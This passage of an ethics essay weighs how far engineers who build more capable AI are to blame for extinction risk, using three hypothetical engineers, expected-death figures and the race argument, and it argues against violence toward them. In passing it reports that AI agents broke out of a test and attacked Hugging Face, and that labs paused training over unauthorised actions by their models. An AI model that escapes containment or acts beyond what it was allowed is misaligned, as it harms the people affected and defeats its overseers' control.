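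Other people found the September statements outrageous. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport accuses the company's staff of building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction and declaring that they have no interest in stopping. The second charge is unfair to Coxon, who had just quit, and to Hubinger, who had declared no such thing. But Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that today's AI agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for their next step, can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to cause other serious harms. So he condemns the engineers partly for a gamble that he thinks they have misjudged. This is consistent for the same reason that Lazar could blame the reckless demolition worker whose building turned out to be empty.

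People who fear extinction from AI also disagree about how harshly to judge the engineers. In one online discussion, a critic of the industry argued that anyone who takes the danger seriously should be willing to call AI developers evil. A researcher who works on making Anthropic's models more capable replied that most people at AI companies have ordinary moral characters or are trying hard to do good. The researcher thought working there was less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company, even if the effects could be much worse. The critic objected that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. This comparison leaves out the probability of those 8 billion deaths, but including it would not answer the researcher's main point, that we can't judge people by arithmetic whose premises they don't accept.

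Another participant replied that ignorance doesn't always excuse people, and that those who work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam still owe something to its victims. The researcher agreed that one could reasonably accuse many AI workers of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this can be a serious failing.

"Negligent" is a better word than "evil" for somebody who should have noticed a danger and didn't. It doesn't fit engineers who say openly that their work might kill everyone. If they continue without a good reason, the usual word is "reckless", so we need to know what each engineer believes before deciding what to accuse them of.

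### Three engineers with the same expected toll

Suppose Nora, Peter and Ruth all work on making an AI company's models more capable. On the evidence, the probability that AI kills everyone is one in a million higher with each of them there than if they left. That is 8,000 expected deaths each, before counting any benefits. If the total risk from AI is 10 per cent, each adds a hundred-thousandth of it.

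| | Nora | Peter | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and her work adds one in a million | his work adds no risk worth considering | her work adds one in a million and removes three in a million |
| Evidence | supports the added risk | supports the added risk, though experts disagree | supports the added risk, but the reduction is hard to check |
| Intention | wants nobody to die | wants nobody to die | wants to prevent deaths |
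| Reasons | pay and interesting problems | pay and interesting problems | making AI safer |
| Alternatives | a good software job elsewhere | a good software job elsewhere | safety research or campaigning elsewhere |
| Contribution | 8,000 expected deaths | 8,000 expected deaths | 8,000 added and, if she is right, 24,000 prevented |

Nora is much like the agent in Single gamble, because she knows the odds, acts for her own gain and could easily do something else. If the job pays $200,000 more than her next best option, Lazar's inference, applied to everyone together, implies that she values each life at no more than $25.

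Under contractualism, everybody could reasonably reject a principle that lets people take such jobs for the money, because she and her colleagues together create the 10 per cent risk. Her job might seem permissible if we consider only her own contribution, since $200,000 matters more to her than a one-in-a-million chance of death matters to any one person. Smith's theory also counts against her. It holds that people have a right against harms that would need little special explanation. If nobody has a plan for controlling a superintelligence, its getting out of control would need little explanation.

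Peter is harder to judge, because people who think a risk is negligible rarely mean that its probability is exactly zero. Suppose he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the people who worry about AI are right, and that if they are, his work adds one in a million to the risk of extinction. By his own estimate, his work then has 80 expected deaths. To bring the figure below one, he would have to be more than 99.98 per cent sure that they are wrong. Few people should be that sure of anything that experts dispute. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, found that the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

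(Peter could object that this reasoning is fanatical, since it lets a tiny probability outweigh nearly everything else. That would be a good reply if the worry came from a stranger with a placard, but it is a weak one when the worry comes from his own managers.)

Whether Peter is blameworthy depends largely on how he reached his view. If he studied the arguments carefully and concluded, like Newport, that these systems can't become superintelligent, he may be wrong but blameless. If he never looked at the arguments, he is negligent, and if he avoided them because he liked his salary, his ignorance is wilful. Philosophers disagree about how much culpable ignorance excuses. On some views, he is to blame only for failing to find out. On others, wilful ignorance is about as bad as knowledge, so if he avoided the arguments, he is nearly as blameworthy as Nora.

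Ruth believes that she lowers the total risk by two in a million, which would save 16,000 lives on average. If she is right, it is hard to find anyone with a complaint against her, because the people she endangers are also the people she protects, and each is safer because of her. Someone who adds up expected deaths will approve, and so will contractualists on both the ex ante and the ex post view. On Kutz's theory, she is still answerable for the dangerous project because she intentionally takes part in it. She might therefore have something to regret even if taking the job was right.

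But her case depends on an estimate that nobody can check. If her safety work lowers the risk by only half of one in a million, she adds 4,000 expected deaths. The researcher in the online discussion thought that working on capabilities at Anthropic lowers the risk overall, but saw about a 25 per cent chance that it is a terrible mistake. With those odds, the work reduces expected deaths if the harm it would do as a mistake is less than three times the good it would do otherwise. An engineer in that position needs to estimate the harm and the good as well as the odds.

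Ruth also has incentives to believe what suits her. Carlsmith worries that a salary, company shares and like-minded colleagues could distort his judgement, and he plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. An engineer who thinks her work makes everyone safer should be able to say what would change her mind. If nothing would, her belief is closer to Peter's wilful ignorance than it seems.

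Some verdicts hold on every theory discussed so far. If Peter and Ruth formed their beliefs responsibly, neither is more blameworthy than Nora, and Peter is not blameworthy at all. Almost certainly, none of the three will have killed anyone by causing extinction. If Nora came to believe that the risk was ten times as high while her circumstances stayed the same, she would be no less blameworthy for staying.

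Other verdicts depend on which theory of blame we accept. How blame varies with probability determines whether Nora is as blameworthy as someone who kills 8,000 people for the same gain. The catastrophe actually happening would make her more blameworthy only if outcome luck affects blame. If her company could replace her so easily that she added no risk, she would be blameless under a theory based on marginal contributions, but not under Kutz's.

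### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Nora might reply that the figure of 8,000 leaves out the lives AI could save. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect us from other threats. He calls this limit his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

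Anyone who blames Nora for the expected deaths from her work also has to count the expected lives it saves, which could be the larger number. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly 7,000 an hour. If advanced AI put an end to death from every cause, which is a very optimistic assumption, and Nora's work brought that forward by seventy minutes, it would save about 8,000 lives, as many as the expected deaths from her work.

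However, by the same arithmetic, waiting is often better. A year's delay would lead to at most 60 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. It is therefore better even for people now alive if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10 per cent and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, an extra year of safety research could easily lower it by that much. Carlsmith similarly doesn't think that medical and economic benefits justify the present risk, and he expects that a delay of at least a few years would benefit even people who care only about themselves.

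The benefits and the risks also fall on different people. Someone dying of cancer has little to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and might gain decades, while a healthy child could lose a whole life and gain little from a cure a few years earlier. Adding up lives hides this difference. Contractualists would consider the child's complaint and the patient's separately, and it isn't obvious whose is stronger.

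Even if the total favours Nora, it may not make her much less blameworthy. The benefits could show that her work is permissible, but she isn't doing it for their sake and would do it without them. Ruth can appeal to such benefits much more easily because she does act for their sake.

### "Someone else will build it"

Carlsmith thinks the only kind of argument that could justify trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else will build it otherwise. Individual engineers often make this argument by saying, "If I leave, they'll hire someone else." That can't reduce Nora's 8,000 expected deaths, because that figure is her marginal contribution, which already allows for her replacement. It can only show that many real engineers add fewer expected deaths than she does.

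A better version of the argument is that the replacement would be worse. Ruth can say this about whoever would replace her, and AI companies say it about each other. According to Häggström, the founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. Other people distrusted DeepMind and founded OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each company hoped to make a dangerous race safer but also added a competitor to it. At most one of them can be the most responsible, so most people who give this reason for building AI must be wrong.

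Häggström stresses that explaining why companies race does not excuse them. He compares their conduct to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will race whatever others do, so a company that stopped alone would not be cooperating with anyone. He supports worldwide restrictions on building superintelligence, and thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race by itself.

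One reader commented below Carlsmith's essay that it reads like a complete case against taking the job. The reader mainly complained that Carlsmith ignores the obvious alternative of opposing the company, for instance by working towards an international treaty. Another reader defended him, suggesting that he weighs the objections differently. The criticism is partly unfair, since Carlsmith argues that people inside a company can help restrain the industry by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he chose not to explain how he compared the job with other work he could do. Someone who takes a job because it lowers the risk has to show that it lowers the risk more than the alternatives would, or give another reason for preferring it.

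Coxon rejects the rivalry argument. According to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, he regards accepting the race as an arrogant gamble that no private company should take. He thinks trying to solve alignment at speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. He is hopeful about agreements between American companies to limit the pace, particularly since July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Preventing a global race may take more, and Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his suggestion of a temporary ban on making models more capable.

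So the rivalry argument depends on how likely the companies are to agree to slow down, which they and their staff can influence. An engineer who says the race is unstoppable while arguing against every proposal to stop it helps make her own excuse true. The argument is more honest coming from someone who signs petitions, supports regulation and would welcome a halt. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

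### Nobody asked the people at risk

The taxi driver in Häggström's thought experiment at least asks his passengers before trying to jump the bridge. Häggström remarks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking. None of the three engineers has asked them either.

It is hard to say what asking them would involve. Doctors need each patient's informed consent. If everyone alive could veto a risky technology in the same way, one objector could block anything that affected the whole world. But if a majority could overrule the objectors, people who refused would still face the risk, and Hansson doubts that this should count as informed consent. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this has happened.

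Permission from elected governments that know about the risk doesn't mean the people at risk have consented, though an engineer might cite it as a defence. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk, and voters who elect a president don't agree to everything he permits.

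The lack of consent matters most for Nora, since she imposes the risk for her own benefit. Ruth can compare herself to a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient to make survival more likely. The comparison is imperfect because the public is conscious and could be asked. But if Ruth is right that everyone is safer because of her, people have little to complain about except that she didn't ask them. Peter thinks he is doing nothing that needs consent, so he can be blamed for not asking only if he can be blamed for thinking that.

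### Why a high expected toll does not license force

Even if Nora were as blameworthy as a mass murderer, it would be a serious mistake to conclude that attacking her to stop her is permissible. We blame people for what they have done or tried to do, but force in defence of others has to be justified by the harm it prevents. For example, no private citizen may attack a retired murderer who no longer threatens anyone, even though he deserves a great deal of blame.

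Philosophers who write about self-defence and the defence of others generally hold that force is justified only if the person it harms is responsible for a specific threat of wrongful harm, the force is likely to avert that threat, and no less harmful way to avert it is available. An attack on an AI engineer meets none of these conditions.

Nora isn't about to kill anyone. Her work adds one in a million to a risk that also depends on later decisions by managers, officials and users. Removing her would prevent a catastrophe in only one case in a million, while an attack would certainly harm her. Violence would probably also increase the danger by making companies more secretive and discrediting people who call for restraint.

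People can also reduce the risk lawfully by campaigning, voting, publishing evidence, suing, resigning or persuading others to resign. Regulators can inspect companies and stop dangerous work. Some of this pressure may already be having an effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while investigating unauthorised actions by their models. A person who finds these methods too slow has a reason to work harder at them, but still no grounds for thinking violence would work better.

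The probabilities are also guesses. A principle that let people use force whenever their own estimate of expected deaths was high enough would also allow attacks on virologists and on ministers who build motorways, so everybody has good reason to reject it. And an outsider can't tell Nora from Peter, who may be innocent, or from Ruth, who may be making everyone safer.

### What can blaming engineers achieve?

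The best-known resignations don't show that blame persuades engineers to resign, though it could. Coxon acted on his own fears. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV reports that he had first gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Both men seem to have left because of what their employers were doing, and outsiders' opinions of them may not have mattered.

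The pressure may work better on companies. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff objections, investigative reporting and public anger have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He thinks that many employees want to do the right thing, and that companies fear losing talented people who decide they are working for the bad guys. Wiblin is campaigning for more of this pressure, so he has an interest in thinking it works. But his explanation is plausible, because a company can ignore a stranger's insult more easily than an objection from a researcher it is desperate to keep.

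He also makes specific accusations, for instance that Anthropic circulated a draft law that would make it very hard for the American government to halt dangerous training. A company can answer a charge like that or change the draft. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon, by contrast, named no project to shut down and published no evidence of particular misconduct. She therefore expects his post to produce more anxiety than change, but adds that its vagueness may make it easier for other researchers to speak up without having to prove anything.

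The post did attract attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report a surge of public interest in AI risk, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. This attention may help bring about regulation. But the post, the company heads' statements and the attack on Hugging Face all came within about two months, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the surge.

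Blame can also harden people's positions. In the online discussion about whether AI developers are evil, some participants drew a comparison with Nazi war criminals. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family died in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent and said it made him less willing to talk to people who drew it. Others pointed to militant vegans, whose accusations of murder seem to put many people off. The critic who wanted to use the word "evil" answered that moral stigma had helped the campaigns against slavery and landmines. Those campaigns stigmatised practices, however, and people can condemn a practice without deciding that everyone involved in it is wicked.

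Blaming people for what they say they believe also discourages them from saying it. Newport was angry at Hubinger and Marks because they were candid about the danger. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers already use milder words with the press than in private. If people are condemned for admitting to a 10 per cent risk but not for saying nothing, fewer will admit to it, and engineers like Peter will have another reason not to look into the question. Critics can avoid rewarding silence by asking every engineer what they think the risk is and how they reached that view, and by blaming those who refuse to find out as readily as those who answer honestly.

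Public shame also works best on people who already have a conscience about their work. Ruth is more likely than Nora to resign because strangers call her a murderer, and Peter will probably think the strangers are deluded. Driving Ruth out adds 16,000 expected deaths if she does lower the risk by two in a million, but prevents some if she is wrong about her work. So people who want to reduce the danger would do better to challenge her reasoning than to shame her. They would also do better to ask Nora and her colleagues to demand a slowdown together, which would be a much smaller sacrifice for each of them than resigning alone and could achieve far more.
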